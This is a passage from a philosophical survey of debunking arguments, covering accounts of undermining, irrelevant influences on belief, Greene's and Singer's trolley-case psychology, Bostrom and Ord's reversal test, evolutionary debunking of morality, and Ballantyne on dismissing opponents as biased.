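It is also often unclear how broadly to describe the process that produced a belief. Fred formed his belief by accepting what another person told him, which is usually a reliable way to learn things, but it is equally correct to say that he accepted what the Fermat Society told him, which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It allows a debunker to condemn the process by describing it narrowly while a defender approves of it by describing it broadly. They can settle the disagreement only by finding out how reliable people are on questions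 of the same kind in similar circumstances.

### The explanationist account

Korman and Locke think that the lack of a suitable explanatory connection to the facts is what undermines a belief. In their main example, Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia and later learns that the author made everything up. Any monarchs there had no influence on the book, so they do not help explain her belief.

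The simplest version of this account requires you to be entitled to think the fact you believe in helps explain your belief. This is far too strict. You believe that the Sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise has not happened yet, so it cannot explain your belief. The same problem affects almost everything we learn by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

One repair is to allow a common cause of the fact and the belief. The past positions and movements of the Earth and the Sun explain both why the Sun will rise and why you expect it to. Korman and Locke reject this repair, using the example of Jack, a physics enthusiast. Whenever Jack hears that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber, a device for detecting particles, he automatically believes that there is a streak in it. He then learns that a neuroscientist who knows no physics implanted this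 habit in him because she liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". Jack should no longer trust the habit. Yet on his own view, the proton is a common cause of the streak and his belief in it.

A better idea is to ask whether the facts that explain a belief also support it. Past sunrises both explain and support your belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. But this test still needs one more change. Suppose Sonya is in a lit room and can see two switches. The one marked "lights" is on, so she concludes that the overhead lights are on, although for all she knows the light is coming through a skylight. She then learns that the switches control another room, so she should drop her conclusion. Yet her conclusion passes the test, judged by what she believed before she learned this. She would have said that the overhead lights helped to explain it, because they allowed her to see the switches,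 and the fact that the lights are on certainly supports the belief that they are on.

Korman and Locke therefore consider only the facts that a person treats as reasons. On their final account, a belief is undermined if the person is not entitled to think that those facts support it, given everything else she should believe. Sonya's reason was the position of the switch, which doesn't support any belief about her own room. Nysha's reason was what she read in the book, which is no support once she knows that the author made it up.

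Bourget and Mendelovici argue against explanationism with the story of Gabby. When she was a child, a random cosmic event gave her an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she had seen or heard of one. As an adult she sees many of them, all red. She then learns about the cosmic event, and that seeing the apples made no difference to her belief, because nothing could have changed it. Bourget and Mendelovici think her belief is still in good standing because she has seen the apples, even though they don't help explain why she holds it.

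Korman and Locke can largely accept this. They say that a belief may lose its current grounds and still be reasonable because the person has others. Gabby would then have lost one basis for her belief and kept a better one. Bourget and Mendelovici expect such a reply and offer another case. Ken wakes up after a party in either Los Angeles or Barbie Land and dimly sees someone in a judge's robe. He is sexist, so he concludes that the person is a man. He then hears someone address the person as "Judge Ken", whom he knows to be the only male judge in Barbie Land. The presence of a male judge explains why Ken saw a robe, so the explanatory connection holds. But in Barbie Land a robe suggests that its wearer is a woman. The name now gives Ken a good reason to think he is looking at a man, and the robe no longer gives him any.

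The final version of Korman and Locke's account may survive this case too, because a robe does not support Ken's belief given what he now knows about judges. But the account then relies very little on what explains his belief. Korman and Locke acknowledge that their account shifts the problem to the question of which facts support which beliefs, and they think it belongs there.

### The probabilistic account

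Bourget and Mendelovici ask about support directly. If P is the claim that someone believes and J is her justification for believing it, their test is whether J is more probable if P is true than if P is false:

p(J | P) > p(J | not-P)

An explanation debunks a person's justification for a belief if she learns from it that the justification doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true. If her only justification is an intuition, the justification to assess is the fact that she has the intuition.

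The test applies to one justification at a time, and a belief is debunked only when no source of justification remains. The fact that Gabby holds her belief is no evidence about the colour of Gala apples, because the cosmic event would have given her the belief whatever colour they were. Her experiences are evidence, because she would be more likely to see red apples if Gala apples were red. Ken's robe fails the test because a woman in Barbie Land is more likely than a man to be wearing one.

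The jury case also becomes less puzzling. The fingerprints and DNA are much more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. The conspiracy theory predicts them just as well as guilt does, so they are not evidence against it. The jurors can still dismiss it because an elaborate plot to plant the evidence was very unlikely to begin with.

In its simplest form, the test misses some bad reasoning. Suppose Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in a professor's class. She infers that Vera is a good student, and from that, that Excellent University will admit Vera to its graduate programme. Each step is sensible. Then Ariadne finds out that the professor helps decide admissions and tends to block his best students. An A+ is still a sign of a good student, and good students are still more likely to get in, but Vera's A+ no longer suggests that she will. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore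 apply the test to every pair of claims in the argument, including pairs more than one step apart.

The test can also be difficult to apply, because you have to ask how likely you would be to have an intuition if the claim were false, even when the claim seems obviously true. Bourget and Mendelovici argue that people make this kind of judgment all the time. Someone who knows he has no lottery tickets can easily say how likely he would be to win if he had half of them. But he can work that out from his share of the tickets. For most intuitions, nobody has measured how often people would have them if they were wrong.

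### Egeland's schema

Egeland doubts that there is any single feature that makes debunking arguments work, and compares philosophers who look for one to explorers searching for Atlantis. His own schema lists several ways in which a belief can go wrong:

1. S believes that p on the basis of motivating reason R.
2. Either R is no normative reason for this belief, or another reason defeats it, or S has not based the belief on it properly.
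3. Therefore, S's belief that p is unjustified.

A motivating reason is what leads someone to believe something, while a normative reason counts in favour of believing it. If Freud is right about religion, believers' motivating reason is a wish, which is not a normative reason. Joyce's argument about morality is a case of defeat, because he allows that a moral intuition might have been a normative reason until we learned where it came from. The remaining possibility is that someone has a good reason but doesn't connect it to the belief in the right way, perhaps because she doesn't see it as evidence. Some theories of what it takes to base a belief on a reason rule out this possibility.

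Egeland's schema and the probabilistic account seem to conflict over Gabby. Her belief is based on the cosmic event, so it is unjustified on Egeland's schema, although her experiences would justify her in believing the same thing. Egeland himself distinguishes between holding a belief justifiably and having a justification for it. The first might matter to someone assessing Gabby's reasoning, but someone who wants to know the colour of Gala apples should ask whether she has a justification, and should not be put off by how she came to her opinion.

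### Upbringing and other irrelevant influences

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on the world. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

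Vavova (2016) starts from Cohen's worry in *Irrelevant Influences*. An irrelevant influence on a belief is something that helped shape it but has no bearing on whether it is true, such as upbringing, nationality or education. Every belief has such influences, so they cannot always be a problem. Egeland points out that you would have thought the Earth was flat if flat-earthers had raised you, and that this is no reason to doubt that it is round.

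Ronald Dworkin thought that the cause of a belief never counts against it. In his view, if you have good reasons for a belief, you can consider yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis gave you no information about Maine.

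She asks you to imagine taking part in an experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find it so compelling that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden messages that made them think the data supported the therapy. They can't tell you which half you were in. It would be silly to reply that pet therapy obviously works and that you were lucky not to get the hidden messages. An experimenter, however, can reasonably assume that nobody has manipulated her. Someone might have, just as she might be a brain in a vat, but you have been told there is a 50% chance that you were manipulated.

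Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. "Independent" means that you must set aside the belief and the arguments and evidence for it. White had considered a stricter rule, on which you must revise a belief unless you have independent reason to think you are reliable, and worried that it would lead to scepticism about everything. Unlike Vavova's rule, the stricter rule would require you to show that you are not a brain in a vat without relying on the experiences in question, which nobody can do.

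Whether Cohen should worry depends on the details. If he knew that a cook at one of the two universities was putting a drug in the food that causes fixed false beliefs, but didn't know which university, he would be in the same position as you were with the puppy. In fact, he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. Their graduates disagreed, so one group had to be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. Vavova thinks he should have become less confident. It would have been different if Harvard's leading critic of the distinction, W. V. Quine, had been very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer very dull. Cohen could then have reasonably suspected that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma.

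White thinks the real problem in such cases is disagreement, and that Cohen should worry because intelligent people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova's best reply is that an irrelevant influence can be troubling even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, or everyone had the same bias, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring.

Many real cases are less clear than these. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning about an irrelevant factor makes a person worry but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that learning this still gives her a reason, though not an obligation, to address the worry, for instance by going back over the evidence.

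### How much debunking should change your mind

Suppose your credence in a claim is 30% before you consider any intuition about it, and the claim then strikes you as wrong. You think you would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were false and 0.6 if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 2/3 gives 2 to 7, so your credence should fall to 2/9, or about 22%.

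Someone then persuades you that you would have been just as likely to have the intuition if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so your credence should return to 30%. It should go no higher, because you have lost an objection to the claim without gaining any evidence for it. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for this reason, and says that undermining one view can at most make the opposite view better justified by comparison.

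Most debunking explanations will be only partly successful. For example, an explanation might show that you would have had the intuition with probability 0.8 if the claim were true. You might also be unsure whether the explanation is correct. If you think it is equally likely to be completely right or completely wrong, the probability of having the intuition if the claim is true is halfway between 0.6 and 0.9.

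| What you think of the intuition | Its probability if the claim is false | Its probability if the claim is true | Your credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| You accept it at face value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 22% |
| You give the debunking explanation an even chance | 0.9 | 0.75 | 26% |
| The explanation partly succeeds | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% |
| The explanation completely succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |

Debunking can raise your credence here by at most about eight percentage points. It would raise it more if the intuition had been stronger evidence against the claim. If you had thought the probability of having the intuition was only 0.1 given that the claim was true, the intuition would have lowered your credence to about 5%. A successful explanation would then bring it back to 30%.

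This assumes that you arrived at 30% without relying on the intuition. But people may judge an argument's premises unlikely partly because its conclusion seems absurd, and then count the absurdity again as a separate objection. This resembles Kahane's philosopher who accepts the categorical imperative because it fits her intuitions. If your 30% was too low for this reason, a successful debunking explanation should raise your estimate above 30%, but you would have to reconsider the premises to find out how far.

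Suppose you also have an intuition in favour of the claim, independent of the one against it and just as strong, with a likelihood ratio of 3/2. The two cancel out and your credence is 30%. If someone debunks only the intuition against the claim, your credence should rise to about 39%. If someone debunks only the intuition in favour, it should fall to 22%. If both explanations succeed, it should be 30% again. A debunker who looks only for the causes of other people's intuitions can therefore move your credence in whichever direction she likes without offering evidence about the claim.

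## Debunking moral intuitions about harm and the status quo

Critics of Peter Singer accuse him of debunking in this one-sided way. Singer, a utilitarian, thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. People often object that utilitarianism conflicts with their moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer replies that many of these intuitions are left over from our evolutionary past and deserve little weight.

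His main example is a pair of cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should throw the switch. In the second, you are on a footbridge over the track, and the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off the bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say you should not push him, although the choice is again between one death and five. The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't separate the cases, because throwing the switch and pushing the stranger would each kill someone.

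Philosophers have looked for a principle that separates the two cases. One proposal is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the others, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would stop only because it hit a large man on the loop. Throwing the switch would then use him as a means, yet most people still think it is right. Singer considers the search for a principle pointless. He thinks the difference between the two intuitions has a psychological explanation and very probably no moral justification.

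### Greene's experiments

Joshua Greene suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response and the thought of throwing a switch that would kill him does not. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene 2001) reports two experiments that he and four colleagues ran to test this. In each one, nine people worked through 60 dilemmas while a scanner measured blood oxygen in their brains, a sign of how active each area is. Some of the dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train.

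The researchers divided the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A dilemma was personal if the proposed action would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal dilemmas included the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

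Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others. Areas linked to working memory were less active, although one of these results did not recur in the second experiment. Greene had also predicted that people who approved of pushing would answer more slowly, because they had to overcome their emotional response. On average, people took 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" to personal dilemmas and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate".

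These results supported Greene's dual-process theory. It holds that automatic emotional responses produce characteristically deontological judgements, such as that you must not push the stranger, and that slower, controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. (Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.)

The difference in response times turned out to be an artefact. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, went back to the original data and found that the difference came from a few scenarios that posed no real dilemma. In one of them, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly said that this was inappropriate, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers.

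An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten people each take seven seconds to judge the footbridge case, and five call pushing appropriate while five call it inappropriate. The same ten people then take three seconds each to condemn the architect. The average time for "appropriate" is seven seconds, and the average for "inappropriate" is (5 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 15, or about 4.3 seconds. Approval seems to take much longer, although in the footbridge case it took the same time as disapproval.

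In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted the correction but argued that newer evidence supports the theory without relying on response times from the flawed set. In one experiment, doing a second demanding task while considering difficult dilemmas slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their other answers. In another, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people did.

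This evidence has its own weaknesses. The demanding task should also have made utilitarian answers less common, but it did not. Some of the patients' damage extended to an area associated with reasoning. The theory may still be roughly right, but Singer can no longer rely on the response times as a sign that some people reason their way past their emotions.

### Berker's objection

Even if the theory is true, Singer still has to explain why people should place less trust in their intuition about pushing. He argues that for most of human history, people lived in small groups and could kill each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate emotional response to this kind of violence. They evolved no such response to killing someone by throwing a railway switch, because that wasn't yet possible. Singer concludes that it makes no moral difference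 whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. The emotional process that produces deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore, deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant and, unlike utilitarian ones, have no real force.

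The second premise is a moral judgement, which brain scans cannot establish. Berker's main objection is that this premise also makes the brain scans irrelevant to the argument. If we delete the word "emotional" from the first premise, the argument is just as good as before. We could also remove the evolutionary history without weakening it. The argument depends only on which features of a case people respond to and whether those features are morally important.

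Debunkers cannot easily avoid the moral premise by arguing that the intuitions are unreliable because they are emotional, since many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. They also cannot assume that the emotional response is a crude mental shortcut. Psychologists could identify the mistake about Linda the bank teller because they already knew the right answer, but there is no agreed answer to the footbridge case.

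The first premise is also doubtful. Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Pushing the tray round will save them but crush a bystander. This counts as personal on Greene's definition, since you would create a new threat that kills someone, but Kamm thinks you may push the tray. Greene has since agreed that the definition doesn't work. A better one might pick out exactly the cases in which people object to killing one person to save five, but then it would no longer be obvious that people are responding to something irrelevant. Not everyone agrees that it makes no difference whether a killer starts a new threat or redirects an old one, though most of us agree that his distance from the victim makes none. Ichikawa raised the same worry about repairing an explanation after a counterexample.

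In a later experiment, Greene and others concluded that people object to intentional harm when the force comes from the agent's own muscles. But Berker noticed that the people who condemned such killings also tended to doubt that the plan would certainly save the five. They may have been judging a case in which the stranger might die for nothing, rather than the case the researchers had in mind. Caution about such a plan is sensible, and tracing their objection to that doubt would not debunk it.

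Berker accepts that neuroscience can provide clues. If a brain area that distinguishes intended from unintended actions became active while people considered the footbridge case, researchers might check whether people were responding to intention. He compares this to a mathematician whose friend suggests a theorem to try. The suggestion may help her find a proof, but once she has the proof, her confidence in the result does not depend on her friend.

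### Greene's principle about unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, describes two ways psychology can bear on ethics. One is to reveal what our judgements respond to. Suppose a study found that jurors gave harsher sentences to defendants of one race, which the jurors themselves might not have realised. To fault their judgements, we would need the premise that race is irrelevant, but everyone in the debate accepts it. This use of psychology seems right, and Berker's objection allows it, since the study would be about behaviour and would not need a brain scanner. It helps much less with the footbridge case, where people disagree about what is relevant.

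The other way depends on how a judgement came about. In a talk for Edge, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually work well, while the manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong but can handle new kinds of problems. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale 2020), a critique of Greene, gives the resulting principle that we should trust conscious reasoning more than our automatic emotional responses when we face unfamiliar problems.

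The reasoning behind this principle is plausible. An experienced firefighter can trust her hunches because years of fighting fires have corrected them. Evolution and culture can also improve automatic responses by trial and error. If experience, evolution and culture have not had a chance to shape our first reaction to a type of problem, that reaction would be correct only by luck. The principle also answers part of Berker's objection, because it gives us a reason to find out whether a judgement is automatic, which psychologists can do. It is a version of process debunking, and we can apply it without first deciding whether personal harm matters.

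But the principle may not discredit the intuition against pushing. On Singer's account, the footbridge case resembles situations our ancestors faced, and the switch case is new. Pushing people to their deaths is a familiar problem, and our automatic response to it is presumably a good one. Greene could answer that pushing someone to save five lives is unfamiliar. Whether the case is familiar then depends on how we describe it, which is the generality problem again.

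Conscious reasoning also needs a starting point. Someone thinking carefully about the footbridge case might begin with the idea that five deaths are worse than one, or that nobody may use another person's body without consent. The principle requires her to think the case over, but it doesn't specify which idea to start from.

### The reversal test

New technologies raise unfamiliar moral problems too. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a safe, affordable way of raising people's intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this judgment comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

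One of their examples of the bias is a study of electricity customers in California. Some of these customers had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price:

| Customers' present service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

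Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any single study of this kind may have another explanation. They rely on a large body of research, some of which rules out the obvious alternatives, such as the cost of switching. This gives them a reason to suspect the bias in debates about enhancement, but they need some way of finding out whether it is really there. The reversal test works as follows:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
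2. Ask whether decreasing it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says that it would, ask why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The idea behind the test is that intelligence could be at any of a wide range of levels, and very few of these can be better than the levels just above and below them. It would be a surprising coincidence if human intelligence were at one of those few.

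We sometimes have good reason to favor the status quo. For example, evolution has probably given humans hearts of about the right size for their bodies. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same is true of intelligence. Larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and doctors can perform caesareans. Abstract thinking is also far more useful now than it was on the savanna.

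Another possible answer is that change is expensive. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer children, but only once, and the benefits would be permanent.

An opponent might also appeal to the risk of unforeseen consequences. Bostrom and Ord reply that these could be good as well as bad. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, its members could not have foreseen literature or science.

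They also consider the view that we should benefit only people who will exist anyway, so that we have no reason to create cleverer people. Most people who hold this view would still think it a mistake to select embryos for low intelligence, so they need to explain why their reasons for thinking this are not also reasons to select for high intelligence.

Because it is hard to weigh all these considerations separately, Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should put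 more poison in the water to prevent this.

Almost everyone would say no. But then they accept a society in which the therapy has made people cleverer, the outcome they rejected when there was no poison. The costs of adapting and the risks are much the same in both cases, so neither easily explains the different answers. In one case, keeping things as they are means keeping intelligence at its present level, and in the other it means not interfering.

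The tests do not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and furniture. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He may pass the test because he seems to think parents already have too much control.

This debunking argument is better than Singer's in one respect. It finds a tension between the opponent's own judgements, so it doesn't need a moral premise that she would reject. It also depends little on psychology. The coincidence is a direct reason to doubt that the present level is best, and it would need explaining even if nobody had heard of status quo bias. The bias only explains why people might have missed that reason.

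The last step of the test is less secure, because people can make good judgements that they cannot explain, as firefighters often do. Bostrom and Ord recognise that opponents of enhancement could also accuse its enthusiasts of a bias towards novelty.

### Whether attachment to what exists is a bias

In one well-known experiment, students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that this may have been rational, since the students may have become attached to their mugs. But they think someone judging whether a policy would be good for society should not just report her attachments.

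G. A. Cohen thought that attachments of this kind can be a response to real value. He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something a little better. For example, it would be strange to destroy a good painting to make a slightly better one on the same canvas. Jacob Nebel has used this idea to defend many of the choices that psychologists attribute to status quo bias.

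If Cohen is right, someone can oppose both raising and lowering intelligence without believing that the present level is best. She may think that we would lose something worth keeping if it changed in either direction. She then has an answer to the reversal test that doesn't depend on the present level being best by coincidence.

This answer works better for paintings and old friends than for average intelligence, which is less clearly an existing thing of value. The answer also has trouble with the poisoned water case. If the reason to preserve people as they are is too weak to justify keeping the poison, it is hard to see how it could justify rejecting the therapy when there is no poison. A conservative could say that people who recover from poisoning are returning to their natural state, but their intelligence would end up higher than it had ever been.

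### Street and Joyce

Singer uses evolution to argue against some moral intuitions but keeps others. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce apply it much more widely. Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She points out that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. Charles Darwin had imagined that if humans lived like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

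Street asks realists how evolution's influence on our values is related to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be mostly correct. A realist could say that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. But it is simpler to suppose that certain values, correct or not, helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Street concludes that we should give up realism, but she does not ask us to give up our values.

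Joyce argues that moral beliefs are unjustified. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair describes Joyce's analogy of a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you discover that someone once slipped you this pill, you should doubt the belief. Joyce thinks evolution did something similar by giving us a capacity for moral judgement because such judgement helped our ancestors cooperate. We also evolved a capacity to judge where boulders are, but that capacity was useful partly because its judgements were accurate.

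Sinclair objects that a belief can respond to moral facts even if its explanation never mentions them. Suppose you judge that it is wrong for Jones to torture someone, and you do so because it causes unwanted agony. If the agony is what makes it wrong, your judgement is sensitive, because had the act not been wrong, it would not have caused agony and you would not have condemned it. Sinclair thinks this reply can fairly assume that torture is wrong, though that may look circular, because Joyce has to show that the evolutionary explanation makes moral beliefs insensitive, and the example shows that it need not.

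A believer in the pill case could not defend herself in this way, because historians know a lot about Waterloo and none of it comes from pills. Nobody has a similar check on morality as a whole. This does not seem to strengthen Joyce's argument under Vavova's rule, which requires an independent reason to think we are mistaken. If we set aside every moral belief, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, and therefore no reason to think that evolution has led us away from it.

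Amia Srinivasan argues that sweeping arguments of this kind undermine themselves. They rely on a premise about justification, for instance that a belief is unjustified if we would hold it whether or not it were true. This premise is also a philosophical judgement, which people presumably accept because of their evolution and education. If such origins discredit moral beliefs, they seem to discredit the premise too.

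A debunker can reply that she is only drawing out the consequences of standards her opponents accept. But they could respond by giving up those standards, since many people are more certain that torture is wrong than they are of any theory of justification. She might do better to argue that evolution made us good at judging evidence, because our ancestors could die if they were wrong about where the lions were. But judging evidence about lions is not much like assessing a general theory of justification, which limits how much this argument helps her.

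### Whether selective debunking can stay selective

Singer needs to keep his argument from applying as widely as Joyce's. He acknowledges that utilitarians have intuitions too, such as that five deaths are worse than one, but he thinks this intuition is rational and did not come from evolution. Natural selection gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours, but there was little selective pressure for concern for humanity in general. He compares the intuition to Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's "from the point of view … of the Universe".

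Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution had nothing to do with the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Singer's argument gives some support to the claim that impartiality is not a direct product of natural selection, but that judgment doesn't follow from impartiality alone. It also requires the belief that death and suffering are bad, which evolution would obviously have favored. Kahane made a similar point in 2014 against a later version of the argument by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. He argued that evolution discredits self-interest and partiality towards one's family only if it also discredits our basic beliefs about what makes a life go well.

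Regina Rini raised a more general problem in 2016. To argue that a psychological process leads people away from the moral truth, you have to make a moral judgement about what that process responds to. That judgement also has a psychological cause, so someone can ask whether the cause is reliable, and answering requires another moral judgement. Rini thinks almost any attempt to debunk a particular moral judgement risks starting this regress. Joyce avoids it because he does not rely on some moral judgements to discredit others. In his lecture slides, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill complains that these debunking arguments make almost no use of discoveries in moral psychology, and that Darwin could have assessed them just as well as we can.

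In practice, the regress does not have to go on for ever. On Vavova's rule, the debunker can rely on a premise until somebody finds a reason to doubt it, and the mere possibility of investigating its cause is not such a reason. For example, when researchers discover that jurors punish one race more harshly, nobody needs a psychological study of the belief that race is irrelevant to guilt. Singer's premise is weaker because many thoughtful people reject it. They think the difference between diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it matters, and they thought so before there were brain-imaging studies of these judgements.

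## Discounting people who disagree because they are biased

Many of Singer's critics are as well informed as he is. Their disagreement is some evidence that he is wrong, unless he has a reason to discount their opinions. People often discount an opinion by calling the person who holds it biased. For example, Hilary Putnam had long talks about politics with his colleague Robert Nozick, and neither persuaded the other. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" made Nozick less perceptive about politics, and he kept his own views.

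In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines the reasoning that we should put less trust in what someone says about a claim because they are biased about it. Ballantyne takes bias to be a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views.

He borrows an example from David Christensen. You are at a contest for high-school musicians and are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks Aksel played better, and then you find out he is Aksel's father.

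Suppose the father would say that Aksel played better with probability 0.98 if that were true, and with probability 0.9 if Kirsten had played better. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so his praise for his son should barely change your mind. But if he had said that Kirsten played better, the likelihood ratio in her favour would have been 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, which is much stronger evidence despite his bias.

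We can easily see why a father might be biased, but bias is harder to establish in most disagreements. Ballantyne examines four strategies for establishing it.

### Dogmatic dismissal and the independence requirement

One strategy starts from your confidence in your own view:

1. Your view of the claim is correct.
2. If your view is correct, anyone who disagrees is mistaken.
3. Your opponent's mistake is not due to a lack of evidence or ability, or to a slip.
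4. A mistake that has none of these causes is probably due to bias.
5. Therefore, your opponent is probably biased.

Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it. It would let you dismiss anybody who disagreed with you, including people who know far more about the subject, so no disagreement would give you a reason to change your mind.

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a requirement that rules it out, which is that when you assess how far to trust someone's opinion about a claim, you must not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion about it. At the contest, you may discount the man's opinion because he is Aksel's father, but not because Kirsten played better. Under Vavova's rule about irrelevant influences, you similarly set aside a belief and the evidence for it when you ask whether you are mistaken.

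The requirement still lets you dismiss an answer that is clearly impossible. Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill, and she gets a figure larger than the whole bill. You can't dismiss her answer on the grounds that yours is different, but you can dismiss it because no share can be larger than the whole, which you can see without doing the sum. Philosophers have found it hard to state the requirement exactly. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's wording and defends a revised version.

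Christensen's requirement is part of the case for what he calls conciliatory views, which tell people to revise many of their controversial opinions when they find that others disagree. Steadfast views more often allow people to keep those opinions. Philosophers on both sides accept that you may discount an opponent if you have good reason to think she is biased.

### Evidence that compels belief

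Peter van Inwagen describes members of the Flat Earth Society who are clever, sincere and familiar with the evidence, including photographs taken from space. He thinks there is nothing left to say about them except that they are "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. A certain body of evidence rationally compels one view of the claim.
2. Your opponent has this evidence but does not hold that view.
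3. The best explanation for this is bias.
4. Therefore, your opponent is probably biased.

Ballantyne accepts that this sometimes works, for example against flat-earthers and against scientists who take oil industry money and deny well-established claims about climate change. He sets it aside because people seldom have such powerful evidence in the disagreements they care about. Van Inwagen himself denies that philosophers have conclusive arguments for any substantive thesis, and Putnam had no conclusive evidence against Nozick.

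The strategy also seems to break the independence requirement, because you have to judge how strong the evidence for the disputed claim is. For the Earth's shape, you can avoid this problem by relying on the agreement among pilots, navigators and astronomers instead of your own reading of the photographs, but you can't do this when the experts are divided.

### Attributing a biasing factor

The case of Aksel's father suggests a more widely useful strategy:

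1. A certain factor tends to bias people's judgements about the claim.
2. This factor is present in your opponent's case.
3. You know of nothing in your opponent's case that would counteract it.
4. Therefore, your opponent is probably biased.

This argument makes no assumption about who played better. Ballantyne includes the third premise because Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouring his own students. If you knew this, you could not infer that he was biased just because he was Aksel's father.

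### Fumerton's claim to know himself better

Richard Fumerton has a bolder reason for discounting other philosophers. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many academics, and that this gives him "a better and more neutral perspective" on many philosophical and political questions. Ballantyne calls the resulting strategy self-exculpating:

1. You are not biased.
2. One side has made a mistake because of bias, rather than because of a slip or a difference in evidence or ability.
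3. Therefore, your opponent is probably biased.

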